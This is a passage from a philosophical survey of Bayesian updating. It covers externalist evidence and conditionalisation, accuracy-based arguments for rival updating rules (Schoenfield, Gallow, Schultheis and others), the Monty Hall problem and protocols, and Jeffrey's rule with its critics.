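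She also argues that metaconditionalisation demands nothing unusual of an ideal reasoner. Conditionalisation already requires an agent to be certain of everything its evidence entails, however hard to work out. To metaconditionalise, the agent takes the proposition it received, forms the proposition that it received it, and conditions on that. This argument is persuasive as long as the agent can use its evidence as an input. On the externalist account of the wall, however, that input depends partly on a lamp that the agent cannot detect. This seems to make metaconditionalisation impossible for the deceived agent, and ordinary conditionalisation faces the same problem because it needs the same input.

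Externalists therefore need an account of which plans are available. Gallow restricts the choice to updates that externalists should regard as available, while Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, start from the fact that agents carry out their plans unreliably.

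## Whether externalists can keep conditionalisation

An externalist who conditionalises ends up certain that the wall is red in the good case and .9 confident in the bad one. Metaconditionalisation has a better expected score. Schultheis calls the problem this creates the Bayesian Dilemma:

1. The rational updating rule is the one with the greatest expected accuracy.
2. By Schoenfield's theorem, that rule is metaconditionalisation.
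3. If externalism is true, e does not always entail Ee, so metaconditionalisation differs from conditionalisation.
4. Externalists must therefore give up either conditionalisation or the claim in step 1.

Externalists cannot simply switch to metaconditionalisation, because it always makes the agent certain of Ee. As Zendejas Medina points out, this contradicts externalism. Gallow reaches a similar result by defining an agent's evidence as the strongest proposition it is now rational for the agent to be certain of. On that definition, a rule that makes the agent certain of Ee also makes Ee part of its evidence, so the agent always knows what its evidence is.

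Changing the credences that the agent starts from doesn't help either. Some Bayesians give the agent a fixed initial prior, its credences before it had any evidence. At each time, the agent conditions this prior on all the evidence it then has. Unlike ordinary conditionalisation, this method allows an agent to lose evidence. If it learns that the wall is red and then hears about the lamps, it can drop "the wall is red" from its evidence and recalculate. But if the initial prior gives .9 to the good case, both rules lead to the same credences about the wall as before. As Zendejas Medina reports, Das has proved a result similar to Schoenfield's for agents that update this way.

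### Why doubts about evidence become doubts about rationality

Gallow, like Isaacs and Russell, assumes that an agent in an externalist situation has evidence that it may be responding irrationally. Schwarz thinks this assumption makes sense, though he admits it is puzzling at first, since being unsure what one's evidence is seems different from being unsure whether one is rational.

An agent that is certain of red in both the good case and the bad case is overconfident in the bad case. The deceived agent's evidence is compatible with both cases, so on that evidence there is some probability that the agent is irrational.

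Williamson's unmarked clock, where the agent can judge the hand's position only to within a minute, leads to the same result. An agent that always matched its beliefs to its evidence would have different beliefs for each position of the hand, but its eyesight is not good enough for its beliefs to track the exact position. So the agent will sometimes treat "1, 2 or 3" as its evidence when its evidence is "2, 3 or 4".

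Schwarz also gives a general argument, which he credits to Gallow. Suppose an agent could respond perfectly to its evidence. Its most accurate option would be to condition on Ee, and in the clock example it would then learn exactly where the hand was. But then Ee would seem to play the role of evidence better than e does. If Ee is the agent's real evidence, the example is no longer externalist, because propositions of the form Ee exclude one another.

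A related argument draws on Isaacs and Russell. Suppose an agent reliably adopts one set of credences whenever e₁ is true and a different set whenever e₂ is true. It cannot adopt both sets when both propositions are true, so it must be responding to which combination is true. The possible combinations form a partition, and it seems natural to identify the agent's evidence with the combination that is true. The propositions an agent might receive as evidence can therefore overlap only if its beliefs do not track them perfectly.

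Schwarz accepts that these arguments are not conclusive. An externalist could insist that the agent always responds correctly but does not know its own credences. Or she could say that evidence is whatever information our senses provide, and stipulate that this does not include the exact position of the hand. If the arguments succeed, an ideally rational agent that knows it is ideally rational is never in an externalist situation. Agents that are in one cannot reliably match their credences to their evidence.

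### A rule for agents that may respond wrongly

Gallow accepts this diagnosis and gives up conditionalisation, mainly because it permits rigged inquiries. In his example, a ball is under one of three cups, and the agent has guessed cup 2. Its opponent will now reveal that cup 1 or cup 3 is empty. If the agent's total evidence will be "not under cup 1" or "not under cup 3", conditioning raises its credence in cup 2 from 1/3 to 1/2 either way. The agent can foresee this, so Gallow thinks it should move to 1/2 immediately. But then conditioning on what is revealed would raise its credence again, to 2/3.

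Gallow considers a reply based on work by Adam Elga. On this reply, the agent now knows that its later self will have updated correctly, but the later self may not know this. The agent should therefore adopt the credence its later self would have if it were told its total evidence, which for cup 2 would return to 1/3. Gallow answers that the later self can work out that 1/2 is the rational credence in cup 2 whichever evidence it has. The later self's uncertainty concerns the other two cups, so it gives the agent no reason to distrust the later self about cup 2.

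To explain his alternative, Gallow imagines an agent in a windowless room with a screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and the agent tries to press the matching button. Each button changes the agent's credences in a way the agent has planned, but the credences are displayed outside the room, where the agent cannot see them. Because the agent's hands shake, it sometimes presses a neighbouring button without noticing.

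The screen stands for what experience teaches the agent, and the buttons stand for its planned responses. If button 2 makes the agent certain that the screen shows 2, pressing it by mistake can leave the agent certain of something false. If button 2 makes the agent certain only that it pressed button 2, it will always be right, but it will be responding to the button instead of the screen. According to Gallow, the agent controls only which button it tries to press, and therefore only the probability of ending up with each set of credences.

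Let Ef now be the proposition that experience teaches f and nothing more, and let Ue be the proposition that the agent adopts the credences it planned for e. Gallow's rule for those credences is

P_new(h) = the sum, over every f that experience might teach, of P(h | Ef) × P(Ef | Ue).

The agent weights each thing that experience might have taught it by how probable it is given that the agent responded as if it had learned e. Suppose that the four numbers are equally likely and that the agent presses the right button with probability .8 and each neighbouring button with probability .1. Pressing button 2 should then give it credence .8 that the screen shows 2, .1 that it shows 1 and .1 that it shows 3. The expected inaccuracy of this plan, summing Brier scores over the four numbers, is .34, compared with .40 for the plan of becoming certain of the number on the button.

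Gallow proves that no other plan available to such an agent has greater expected accuracy. The proof assumes a strictly proper accuracy measure that adds up separate scores for each credence, where each score depends only on the credence and whether the proposition is true. In the published version of the paper (2021), Gallow presents the rule as one that anyone whose learning dispositions maximise expected accuracy will follow.

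The red-wall agent responds in both cases as if it had learned that the wall is red. There is a .9 chance that experience taught it this and a .1 chance that experience taught it nothing new. By Gallow's rule, its credence that the wall is red should be

1 × .9 + 0 × .1 = .9.

The agent therefore keeps its prior credence in both cases, so it cannot use the wall to rig an inquiry. If the agent were certain to respond correctly, Gallow's rule would reduce to metaconditionalisation and give the agent credences of 1 and 0 in the two cases.

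The rule can also make an agent suspect its own senses. In another of Gallow's examples, someone bites into a pear without knowing whether Sabeen has given her a drug that makes her judgements of taste unreliable. Suppose the chance of a sour pear is one in a million, the chance that she is drugged is one half, and a drugged person is equally likely to judge a pear sweet or sour. If she judges the pear sour, the rule makes her almost certain that she is drugged.

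It also determines the new credence that Jeffrey's rule leaves unspecified. If someone looks at a cloth in dim light and responds as if it were blue, her new credence that it is blue is the probability, given her response, that experience taught her it is blue.

An externalist may be disappointed that, on Gallow's rule, an agent seeing a red wall in good light is no more confident that it is red than a classical internalist would be. Externalism seemed to have an advantage against the sceptic because such an agent could rule out the lamp, but on this rule it cannot. Gallow also gives no advice to agents he calls extremely modest, which might end up with credences they had not planned for any situation.

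### Planning without anything that counts as evidence

Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, explains that the standard picture of updating requires an agent to be perfectly sensitive to some aspect of the world. The agent must be sure to update on e if e is true and sure not to if e is false. Real agents lack this sensitivity, so Isaacs and Russell evaluate plans by what happens when an agent carries them out unreliably. An agent that plans to be fully confident in every truth, for example, will probably end up fully confident in some falsehoods.

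An agent's beliefs may still distinguish perfectly between some possible facts. Isaacs and Russell say that information about those facts plays the classical role of evidence, and that the usual accuracy argument supports planning to conditionalise on it. They extend this kind of argument to some cases where an agent's beliefs do not perfectly track any non-trivial fact.

If the red-wall agent responds the same way in both cases, its best plan is still to stay at .9. A noisier version shows how an agent can have a best plan without evidence in the classical sense. Suppose the agent can react to the wall either strongly or weakly. The strong reaction occurs with probability .95 in the good case and .6 in the bad case.

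| | Good case | Bad case | Most accurate credence in red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong reaction | .855 | .060 | .93 |
| Weak reaction | .045 | .040 | .53 |

If the agent plans to adopt a credence of .93 or .53, depending on its reaction, its expected inaccuracy is about .077, compared with .09 if it stays at .9 regardless. It could not reach these two credences by conditioning on a proposition about the wall and the lamp alone, which could only give 0, .9 or 1. It could reach them by conditioning on which reaction it had, but an externalist may doubt that it always knows this. The agent can carry out the plan without knowing, as long as each reaction triggers the planned credence.

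The approach supports conditionalisation when an agent's beliefs track some fact perfectly, but externalists think that this is rare. Those who want to keep the rule mainly need support for cases of imperfect tracking, where the approach helps them least. The agent also has to know roughly how often it makes each kind of mistake, and it may have learned this from experiences that are open to the same mistakes.

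### Which plans an agent must carry out

Zendejas Medina tries to save conditionalisation by examining plan coherence, the premise that takes the accuracy argument from plans to beliefs. Plan coherence requires a rational agent to carry out its best earlier plan. It cannot apply to every plan, since nobody is irrational for failing to carry out a plan to believe whatever is true.

There are two natural ways to limit the principle for an agent that learns e:

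- The agent must carry out the plan that it considered best on the condition that e is true.
- The agent must carry out the plan that it considered best on the condition that Ee is true.

If e and Ee are equivalent, the two versions require the same thing. They differ for the deceived agent in front of the wall, whose evidence e is only that it is in one of the two cases. The best plan conditional on e is to have a credence of .9, and the best plan conditional on Ee is to have a credence of 0. Schoenfield's argument for metaconditionalisation needs the second version. Zendejas Medina rejects that version and keeps the first, which allows the agent to be certain in the good case and .9 confident in the bad one, as conditionalisation recommends.

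The argument against the second version is an analogy with poker. Before the next card is dealt, a player works out that she should raise if she has the best hand. The card gives her the best hand, but she cannot see the other players' cards, and their behaviour suggests that she is losing. She is not required to raise, because she has not learned that she has the best hand. Similarly, the deceived agent has learned e without learning Ee.

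Zendejas Medina supports this with two principles of practical reasoning. If what an agent learns rules out no possibility in which p is true, its preferences among plans for p should stay the same. And if its evidence entails p, it should carry out the plan for p that it prefers. An agent that learns e has evidence that entails e and rules out no possibility in which e is true, so it should carry out the plan for e that it already preferred. The same reasoning does not work for Ee, because the agent's evidence may not entail Ee. He uses the resulting principle to give two new arguments for conditionalisation, one from accuracy and one from practical planning. Neither requires an agent to know what its evidence is.

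The poker example supports the claim that an unlearned condition creates no obligation, but it is less clear that the deceived agent is like the player. The player's behaviour does not depend on the hidden cards, so she could not have raised only when she had the best hand. But an agent that conditionalises correctly responds differently in the two cases, so its response depends on the hidden lamp. An agent capable of this could equally have planned a response of 0. Zendejas Medina can say that the agent had no duty to plan this, but before looking, the agent would still expect that plan to be more accurate.

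This happens because the best plan for e need not be the best plan for Ee. When the agent works out that .9 is best on the condition that it is in one of the two cases, most of the weight comes from the good case. But it will use the plan only in the bad case, where .9 is a poor credence. Defenders of the first version therefore have to deny that a plan should be judged by how it does in the situations where the agent will use it.

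### Trying to identify one's evidence

Schultheis thinks the usual argument for the dilemma fails for a different reason. An agent follows a rule when it ends up with the credences the rule recommends, and adopts a rule when it intends or plans to follow it, which it may fail to do. If an agent looking at the unmarked clock mistakes its evidence and conditions on the wrong range of positions, it has adopted conditionalisation without following it.

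Schoenfield's theorem compares the credences that the rules recommend. According to Schultheis, the agent should instead compare the credences it would have if it adopted each rule:

The expected inaccuracy of adopting rule g is the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × I(the credences the agent would have in w if it adopted g, w).

The two comparisons agree if the agent always identifies its evidence correctly. Externalists hold that even an ideally rational agent who pays close attention may fail to do so. The theorem therefore does not show that such an agent should adopt metaconditionalisation.

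Schultheis then rebuilds the dilemma without assuming that the agent is infallible. Let R be the proposition that the agent has guessed its evidence correctly. Accurate metaconditionalisation is the rule of conditioning on both Ee and R:

P_new(h) = P(h | Ee and R).

An agent that adopts this rule uses its guess about its evidence in place of e. Let x be its prior credence in R. Schultheis's continuity argument then has four steps:

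1. If x is 1, the agent is certain that it will follow any rule it adopts. If conditionalisation and metaconditionalisation differ in some situation where it guesses correctly, Schoenfield's theorem implies that metaconditionalisation has the lower expected inaccuracy.
2. Now let x vary, and hold fixed what the agent believes on the supposition that it guessed correctly and on the supposition that it did not.
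3. As x approaches 1, the expected inaccuracy of adopting each rule changes continuously, without any sudden jump.
4. The gap in step 1 therefore cannot close immediately when x falls below 1. If x is close enough to 1, accurate metaconditionalisation still does better.

How close x must be depends on the example. In some models of the unmarked clock, anything over 50 per cent is enough. The argument does not require that evidence be true or that the agent have access to it. Externalists might object that people do not usually guess what their evidence is before they update. Schultheis replies that the "guess" can stand for whatever proposition the agent conditions on, which may not be its evidence.

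We can apply this to the red wall. Suppose that the agent always identifies its evidence correctly in the good case. In the bad case, it does so either never or half the time, and otherwise it responds as if it had learned that the wall is red. Its expected inaccuracy about the wall's colour is as follows:

| What the agent adopts | Never correct in the bad case | Correct half the time in the bad case |
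| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditionalisation | .100 | .0905 |
| Accurate metaconditionalisation | Undefined | .050 |
| Staying at .9 | .090 | .090 |
| Gallow's rule | .090 | .047 |

Schultheis's theorem does not cover the original version of the example, because the agent is never right about its evidence in the bad case. Accurate metaconditionalisation is therefore undefined for that evidence. Even here, an agent that tries to conditionalise does badly. It becomes certain in both cases and scores .100, which is worse than the .081 it would have scored if it had succeeded. If the agent is sometimes right about its evidence in the bad case, however rarely, accurate metaconditionalisation scores better than trying to conditionalise.

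The continuity argument compares only two rules, so it does not show that accurate metaconditionalisation is the best one. Gallow's rule does slightly better in the right-hand column. Externalists could also say that some agents are too unsure about their evidence for the argument to apply. But as Schultheis points out, they would then need a natural class of fallible agents for whom conditionalisation is the most accurate rule, and it is hard to see why that class should exclude every agent that is fairly good at identifying its evidence.

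### Comparing rules across learning situations

Meehan and Zhang, in *Bayes Is Back* (2025), accept that conditionalisation is not the most accurate rule in every learning situation. They propose judging a rule by its total expected accuracy across learning situations. They also propose a condition, global evidential constancy, which roughly requires a rule to treat the same evidence alike across those situations. They show that, among the rules that meet this condition, conditionalisation has the highest total expected accuracy across all learning situations, including ones where an agent may not know what its evidence is.

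A small model of the red wall suggests why this might be so. If evidence is always true, the agent's evidence in each of the two cases either is trivial, leaving both cases open, or identifies the case, so there are four possible learning situations. Let x be the agent's credence that the wall is red after it receives trivial evidence.

| Learning situation | Evidence in the good case | Evidence in the bad case | Expected inaccuracy from x |
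| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent always learns which case it is in | {good} | {bad} | 0 |
| The original example | {good} | {good, bad} | .1x² |
| The reverse of the original | {good, bad} | {bad} | .9(1 − x)² |
| The agent keeps its eyes shut | {good, bad} | {good, bad} | .9(1 − x)² + .1x² |

Metaconditionalisation responds to the same evidence in three different ways, setting x to 0 in the original example, to 1 in the reverse and to .9 if the agent's eyes are shut. If a rule must use the same x everywhere, its total expected inaccuracy is 1.8(1 − x)² + .2x², which is lowest when x is .9, the value conditionalisation recommends. The original example favours a lower credence and its reverse favours a higher one, and the two effects cancel out.

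In this model, the result depends on giving all four situations equal weight. The best value of x would be about .82 if the agent considered only the original example and the one with its eyes shut, weighted equally, and 0 if it considered only the original example. An agent that knows which situation it is in may wonder why it should care how its rule would do in the others. The reverse situation is also hard to imagine, because the agent would have to be able to tell when a lamp was imitating a red wall, yet be in doubt when the wall really was red.

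Defenders of constancy can answer that what a piece of evidence supports should not depend on how likely the agent was to receive it. That is plausible if evidence is all an agent has to reason from. But if static gives Schoenfield's listener no evidence, a constant rule must leave her credence in rain the same whether her radio was on or off. This is awkward, because she knows whether it was on and knows that a working radio would probably have picked up a report.

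### Following a rule or attempting it

The five answers differ on whether to judge a rule by what happens when an agent follows it or by what happens when an agent tries to follow it. Zendejas Medina judges plans by the acts they recommend, and the model of Meehan and Zhang's proposal likewise scores the credences that a rule recommends. On this approach, externalists can keep conditionalisation only by limiting which plans an agent must carry out or by counting situations other than the one the agent is in. Gallow, Isaacs and Russell, and Schultheis take the agent's mistakes into account. On their approach, the best rule for an agent depends on which mistakes it tends to make, and conditionalisation has no special status.

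If the question is what an agent's evidence supports, it makes sense to judge a rule by the results of following it correctly, because an agent's carelessness does not change what her evidence supports. But the accuracy argument is about what to plan, and someone comparing plans in advance should allow for the chance of carrying them out badly. Externalists have particular reason to do this, since the fallibility that motivates their view also makes it likely that agents will misidentify their evidence.

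Judging rules by attempts to follow them has its own problem, because an attempt can go wrong at more than one stage. Under guess conditionalisation, a rule Schultheis discusses, a fallible agent conditions on the fact that it made a certain guess about its evidence. An argument like Greaves and Wallace's would show that this is the most accurate rule, provided the agent is never wrong about what it guessed. But an externalist who thinks agents can be wrong about whether they feel cold should also think they can be wrong about their own guesses.

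## Conditioning on how the information was produced, and on uncertain evidence

The difficulties for externalist conditionalisation arise when agents misidentify their evidence. But an agent that receives only true reports and never mistakes one for another can still go wrong by conditioning on a report's content alone. If the reporter could have said several true things and chose one, the choice may provide information that the content does not.

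### Monty Hall

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and a goat is behind each of the others. The car is equally likely to be behind any door. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch to door 2.

If she conditions on "the car is not behind door 3", she rules out one of three equally likely possibilities. Her credence is then 1/2 for each of the other two doors, so she has no reason to switch.

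To condition on "the host opened door 3", she must consider how likely he was to do so in each case. Suppose he always opens a door that she did not pick and that hides a goat, tossing a fair coin to choose if there are two.

| Car behind | Prior credence | Chance that he opens door 3 | Prior × chance | New credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
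| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her credence in door 1 stays at 1/3, so she should switch. The host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, but might have opened door 2 if it was behind door 1. Conditioning only on the fact that the car isn't behind door 3 leaves out this difference.

She could have spotted the mistake before he opened anything, because conditioning on the content would raise her credence in door 1 to 1/2 whichever door he opened. Salow and Gallow object to this kind of foreseeable rise. Gallow's three-cups example has the same structure, except that he stipulates that the agent's evidence is only that one cup is empty.

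The answer of 1/3 depends on how the host behaves, and *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* points out that the usual statement of the puzzle does not specify this. Let q be the chance that he opens door 3 if the car is behind door 1. If he must reveal a goat behind a door she did not pick, her new credence in door 1 should be q/(1 + q). This is 0 if he always opens door 2 when he can, and 1/2 if he always opens door 3 when he can. Her credence should also be 1/2 if he opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat.

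### Protocols

A protocol is a rule that fixes what the reporter will say in each situation. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern credit Glenn Shafer's 1985 work and a later paper by Halpern and Tuttle with explaining that people go wrong in puzzles like this one because they condition in the wrong space of possibilities.

The "naive" space for Monty Hall contains only the three possible locations of the car. The "sophisticated" space contains each possible combination of car location and host action. "The host opened door 3" is a proposition only in the sophisticated space, so an agent using the naive space cannot condition on it. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) likewise attributes the problem to the choice of space, not to conditioning itself. Hutchison (1999) is harsher and finds the standard interpretation of conditional probability dramatically unsatisfactory.

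The sophisticated space can be hard to construct, because an agent may not know how the reporter chooses, or even what else the reporter could have said. If the contestant has no idea what q is, her credence in door 1 could reasonably be anything from 0 to 1/2 after the host opens door 2 or door 3. She therefore knows in advance that her precise credence of 1/3 will become a range. The statisticians Gong and Meng study paradoxes of this kind, and Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, agrees with them that the notion of updating becomes problematic once probabilities are imprecise.

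### When the two updates agree

An agent can safely condition on the content of a report if the report is equally probable in every world where its content is true and impossible in every other world. Let U be the content, and let c be the probability of the report in each world where U is true. For any such world w,

P(w | the report) = P(w) × c / (P(U) × c) = P(w) / P(U) = P(w | U).

The c cancels, so how often the reporter makes the report does not matter. Conversely, if the two updates agree about every world, the probability of the report must be the same throughout U. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, because the reporter replaces the exact truth with a coarser statement with a probability that does not depend on which U-world is actual.

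The condition is weaker than Schoenfield's requirement that e and Ee be equivalent for the agent. The listener in the radio example does not meet that requirement, but when she receives the report of rain, both updates make her certain of rain. They differ only about whether the radio picked up the report. It had a .75 chance of doing so if it was raining, so conditioning on rain leaves her .75 confident that it did.

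Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold only if the possible reports exclude one another. If they overlap, the reporter sometimes has a choice, and the choice can depend on the facts. In an example from *Robust Probability Updating*, someone rolls a die and announces either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", tossing a coin to choose if both are true. If the die is fair and you hear "1, 2, 3 or 4", conditioning on the content gives each of these numbers a credence of 1/4. But a roll of 1 or 2 always leads to this announcement, while a roll of 3 or 4 leads to it only half the time. The right credences are therefore 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. Conditioning on the content can't be correct for both announcements, however the announcer chooses between them.

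The same is true of Monty Hall. If the host opens door 3 whenever he can, conditioning only on the content gives the right answer when he opens door 3. But when he opens door 2, the car must be behind door 3, and an agent that conditions only on the content still gives door 3 a credence of 1/2.

Overlapping reports are harmless if something unconnected with the facts determines which question the reporter answers. Grünwald and Halpern describe a process that picks a sensor at random and reports whatever that sensor detects. Similarly, if the contestant asks "Is the car behind door 3?" and the host has to answer truthfully, he will say "no" whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so on hearing "no" she should raise her credence in door 1 to 1/2. She learns the same fact about door 3 in the original puzzle, but there the host chooses which fact to tell her.

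An agent cannot always tell whether coarsening at random holds from how often it receives each report. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem of Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of report frequencies is compatible with the condition, but they add that satisfying it may require very restrictive assumptions. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, if the host sometimes opens door 2 and sometimes door 3, the condition can hold only if the car is always behind the contestant's door or never behind it.

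### Evidence that makes nothing certain

An agent that distrusts a report might prefer Jeffrey's rule, which makes nothing certain but needs the new credence in e as an input. For the glimpse of the feed through steam, that input was .9, up from .75.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a different input, which he called virtual evidence. The agent estimates how many times more probable the glimpse would be if the feed showed "closed" than if it did not, then multiplies its prior odds by this likelihood ratio. A prior credence of .75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, so a likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a credence of .9.

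The two methods agree here, but Pearl's separates what the agent saw from what it already believed. If the agent had started with a credence of .5, the same likelihood ratio would have raised it only to .75. The figure of .9 that Jeffrey's rule uses already includes the agent's prior, so it would be wrong for an agent with a different prior.

Likelihood ratios also make it easier to combine sources. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider someone who is 40 per cent confident of something and reads a columnist who is 80 per cent confident of it. If she reads several columns, the order in which she reads them should not affect her final credence, and they show that this requirement strongly favours multiplying the odds over averaging the credences. Her odds of 2 to 3 and the columnist's odds of 4 to 1 give 8 to 3, or a credence of about .73.

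But multiplying likelihood ratios is a mistake if the sources are not independent. Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, discusses an objection by Daniel Garber about someone who has the same unclear experience nine times in a row. If each glimpse of the feed had a likelihood ratio of 3, nine glimpses would take the agent from odds of 3 to 1 to 59,049 to 1, although the agent learned almost nothing from the last eight. Konek answers that after one glimpse, the agent should expect to see much the same thing again whatever the feed shows. The likelihood ratio for each later glimpse is therefore close to 1.

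Updating on some uncertain reports requires even more knowledge of the protocol. In Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, Judy is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters company's area. Under a common generalisation of Jeffrey's rule, she adopts the credences that fit the message and are closest to her old ones, as measured by relative entropy. This raises her credence that she is in Blue territory from .5 to about .53. As Grünwald and Halpern note, any odds other than even would also have raised it. She could therefore foresee the rise before hearing the odds.

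### Discrediting a source

Jonathan Weisberg objects that an agent using Jeffrey's rule cannot properly undo an update when it learns that the source was unreliable. Such news is an undercutting defeater, which means it removes the support that an experience gave to a belief without being direct evidence that the belief is false.

Suppose that before looking at a wall, an agent has credence .5 that it is red and, independently, .1 that a red lamp is on. A red wall looks red in either light, and a white wall looks red only under the lamp. The wall looks red, and then the agent learns that the lamp is on. If it conditions on how the wall looks, and then on the news, its credences are as follows:

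| | Before looking | After the wall looks red | After the news about the lamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red wall, white light | .45 | .82 | 0 |
| Red wall, red lamp | .05 | .09 | .50 |
| White wall, red lamp | .05 | .09 | .50 |
| White wall, white light | .45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total credence in red | .50 | .91 | .50 |

The news returns the agent's credence in red to .5, as it should, since under the lamp every wall looks red.

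Now suppose that the agent uses Jeffrey's rule instead, and the experience takes its credence in red directly to .91. The news then has no effect:

1. Before looking, the agent thought the lamp equally likely to be on whether the wall was red or white.
2. Jeffrey's rule changes how confident the agent is that the wall is red, but not its credences given that the wall is red or given that it is white. Philosophers call this property rigidity.
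3. After looking, the agent therefore still thinks that the lamp is equally likely to be on whatever the wall's colour.
4. So the lamp is still irrelevant to the colour, and the agent stays at .91 when it learns that the lamp is on.

Konek thinks that the problem affects almost every use of Jeffrey's rule, since nearly any experience could turn out to have an unreliable cause.

Wagner (2011) argues in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* that Weisberg applies the rule to the wrong set of possibilities. If the agent applies it to the four combinations of wall and light, with the credences in the middle column as inputs, the news about the lamp has the right effect. But in this small example the agent would have to know all its new credences before using the rule. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) recommends a more modest use of the rule,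 in which the agent updates its credences in particular propositions without assuming rigidity across all its credences.

Others look for the missing connection outside the rule. Miller argues that conditionalisation is only part of a Bayesian account of perception, and that the other part can make the colour of a bicycle probabilistically dependent on whether one's colour vision is working. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, proposes a new rule for cases where what an agent learns from an experience depends on which background theory is true. For example, the agent learns that the wall is red on the theory that the light is white, but learns much less on the theory that the lamp is on.

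### Where the new credences come from

David Christensen makes the related complaint that Jeffrey's rule doesn't explain how an agent's background beliefs affect its response to experience. Jeffrey was content to leave this to training. A pathologist who examines cells under a microscope may have good reason to be 80 per cent confident of a diagnosis without being able to describe what she noticed.

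Konek tries to say more. On his rule, an agent that has had an experience estimates the chance of having that experience in each possible world w. Its new credences are

P_new(w) = P(w) × (estimated chance of the experience in w) / (the sum of these products over all worlds).

In the red wall example, the estimates are 1 for the top three rows and 0 for the bottom one, which gives the figures in the table. Konek shows that his rule agrees with Jeffrey's only if the experience is equally probable in all the red-wall worlds, and equally probable in all the white-wall worlds. This is coarsening at random applied to each colour separately. Grünwald and Halpern also use a generalised form of coarsening at random to justify Jeffrey's rule. The white-wall worlds do not satisfy Konek's condition, because a white wall always looks red under the lamp and never does in white light. Weisberg's problem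 therefore has the same source as the mistake about Monty Hall.

In Konek's example, a person's arm starts to tingle, and her credence that she will have a heart attack jumps from .001 to .99. She then estimates the chance that she would react this way at .99 if she is having a heart attack. If she is not, she estimates it at .1 if she has been leaning on her elbow and .01 if she has not, and she considers leaning and not leaning equally likely. By Konek's rule, her credence should be only about .018, and it should fall to about .01 if she learns that she was leaning on her elbow.

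Even a small chance of misreading the evidence can matter. Konek describes a woman who expects an HIV test to be positive with probability .05. The result looks positive to her, but she thinks there is a .01 chance that anxiety would make her misread a negative result as positive. She should then be only .84 confident that the test was positive.

Konek's proposal involves the same calculation as conditioning on one's experiences, but he argues that it differs because an agent does not need any credences about an experience before having it. The agent only has to update as if it had held such credences. This difference matters for creatures that cannot list their possible experiences in advance.

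He also argues that an agent that violates the rule could have had a series of credences with higher expected accuracy under every possible chance function. This supports using some set of estimates consistently, but it does not show which estimates are right, since an agent that badly underestimates how often lamps mislead it can still follow the rule perfectly.

### When the source is one's own reasoning

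Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, treats perception like an instrument that reads either "p" or "not p". If it is right with probability r whichever is true, then

P(p | it reads "p") = P(p) × r / (P(p) × r + (1 − P(p)) × (1 − r)).

If the agent learns that the instrument does no better than chance, r is .5 and the formula reduces to P(p). An agent that started at .8 therefore returns to .8.

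Schoenfield argues that this solution does not extend to doubts about one's own reasoning. Suppose a pilot is .5 confident that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She reads the gauges, works out what they imply and becomes confident that she does. Ground control then tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a condition in which pilots feel normal but judge this kind of evidence no better than chance. Many philosophers think that she should go back to .5. But before the flight, she did not think her mental state had any bearing on what the gauge readings show about the fuel, so under ordinary conditionalisation she should remain confident.

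Suppose that she treats her judgement as an instrument reading instead:

1. The reading is "the gauges support having enough fuel". If discrediting it should return her to .5, she must initially have been .5 confident that they support this, and otherwise thought that they support the opposite.
2. If she was evenly divided about what the gauges support, the gauges alone should leave her .5 confident that she has enough fuel. They therefore support neither conclusion.
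3. If she realises this, she can't sensibly judge that the gauges support having enough fuel, so there is no such reading for her to condition on.

The argument counts only against the idea that the pilot is unsure what it is rational to believe. Schoenfield suggests that the pilot sets her immediate credences by treating her more reflective ones as an expert, and that she stops doing so when she hears about the hypoxia. This is a model of how people respond to such news, not a theory of ideal rationality.

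### How a proposition came to be true

Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, thinks that conditionalisation also neglects how a proposition came to be true. Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. Conditioning on this gives a credence of .25/.75, or 1/3, that both did. Whether this is right depends on how you learned it:

- If a sign announces that it is not the case that neither coin landed heads, 1/3 is right.
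- If you see the coin on the left land heads, but cannot tell whose it is, your credence should be 1/2, because the other coin is still as likely to be tails as heads.
- If you see a coin showing heads on two occasions, and think there is an even chance that you saw different coins, your credence should be .5 × 1 + .5 × .5 = .75.

The sign is equally probable in all three situations where at least one coin landed heads, so it satisfies the agreement condition. Seeing heads on the left doesn't satisfy it, because that is impossible if only the right-hand coin landed heads.

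Yablo's alternative, active conditioning, is indebted to Konek's rule. The agent considers each fact x that the learning event might have presented to it, and sets

P_new(h) = the sum, over every x, of P_new(the event presented x) × P(h | the event presented x).

In the example with one visible coin, you are equally likely to have seen Al's coin or Betty's. Your credence that both landed heads is 1/2 given either possibility, so it is 1/2 overall.

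Yablo says that conditionalisation gives the wrong answer in almost every case of this kind. It does if an agent conditions on "at least one coin landed heads", but an agent that conditions on its total evidence would use "the coin on the left landed heads" and also get 1/2. Yablo admits that nothing is definitively wrong with this approach, but he objects that a full description of how one learned something is often bafflingly complex, and that nobody could work out in advance what it would support. The objection is much stronger for the two sightings, where your credence depends on exactly how the coins looked, than for the single sighting.

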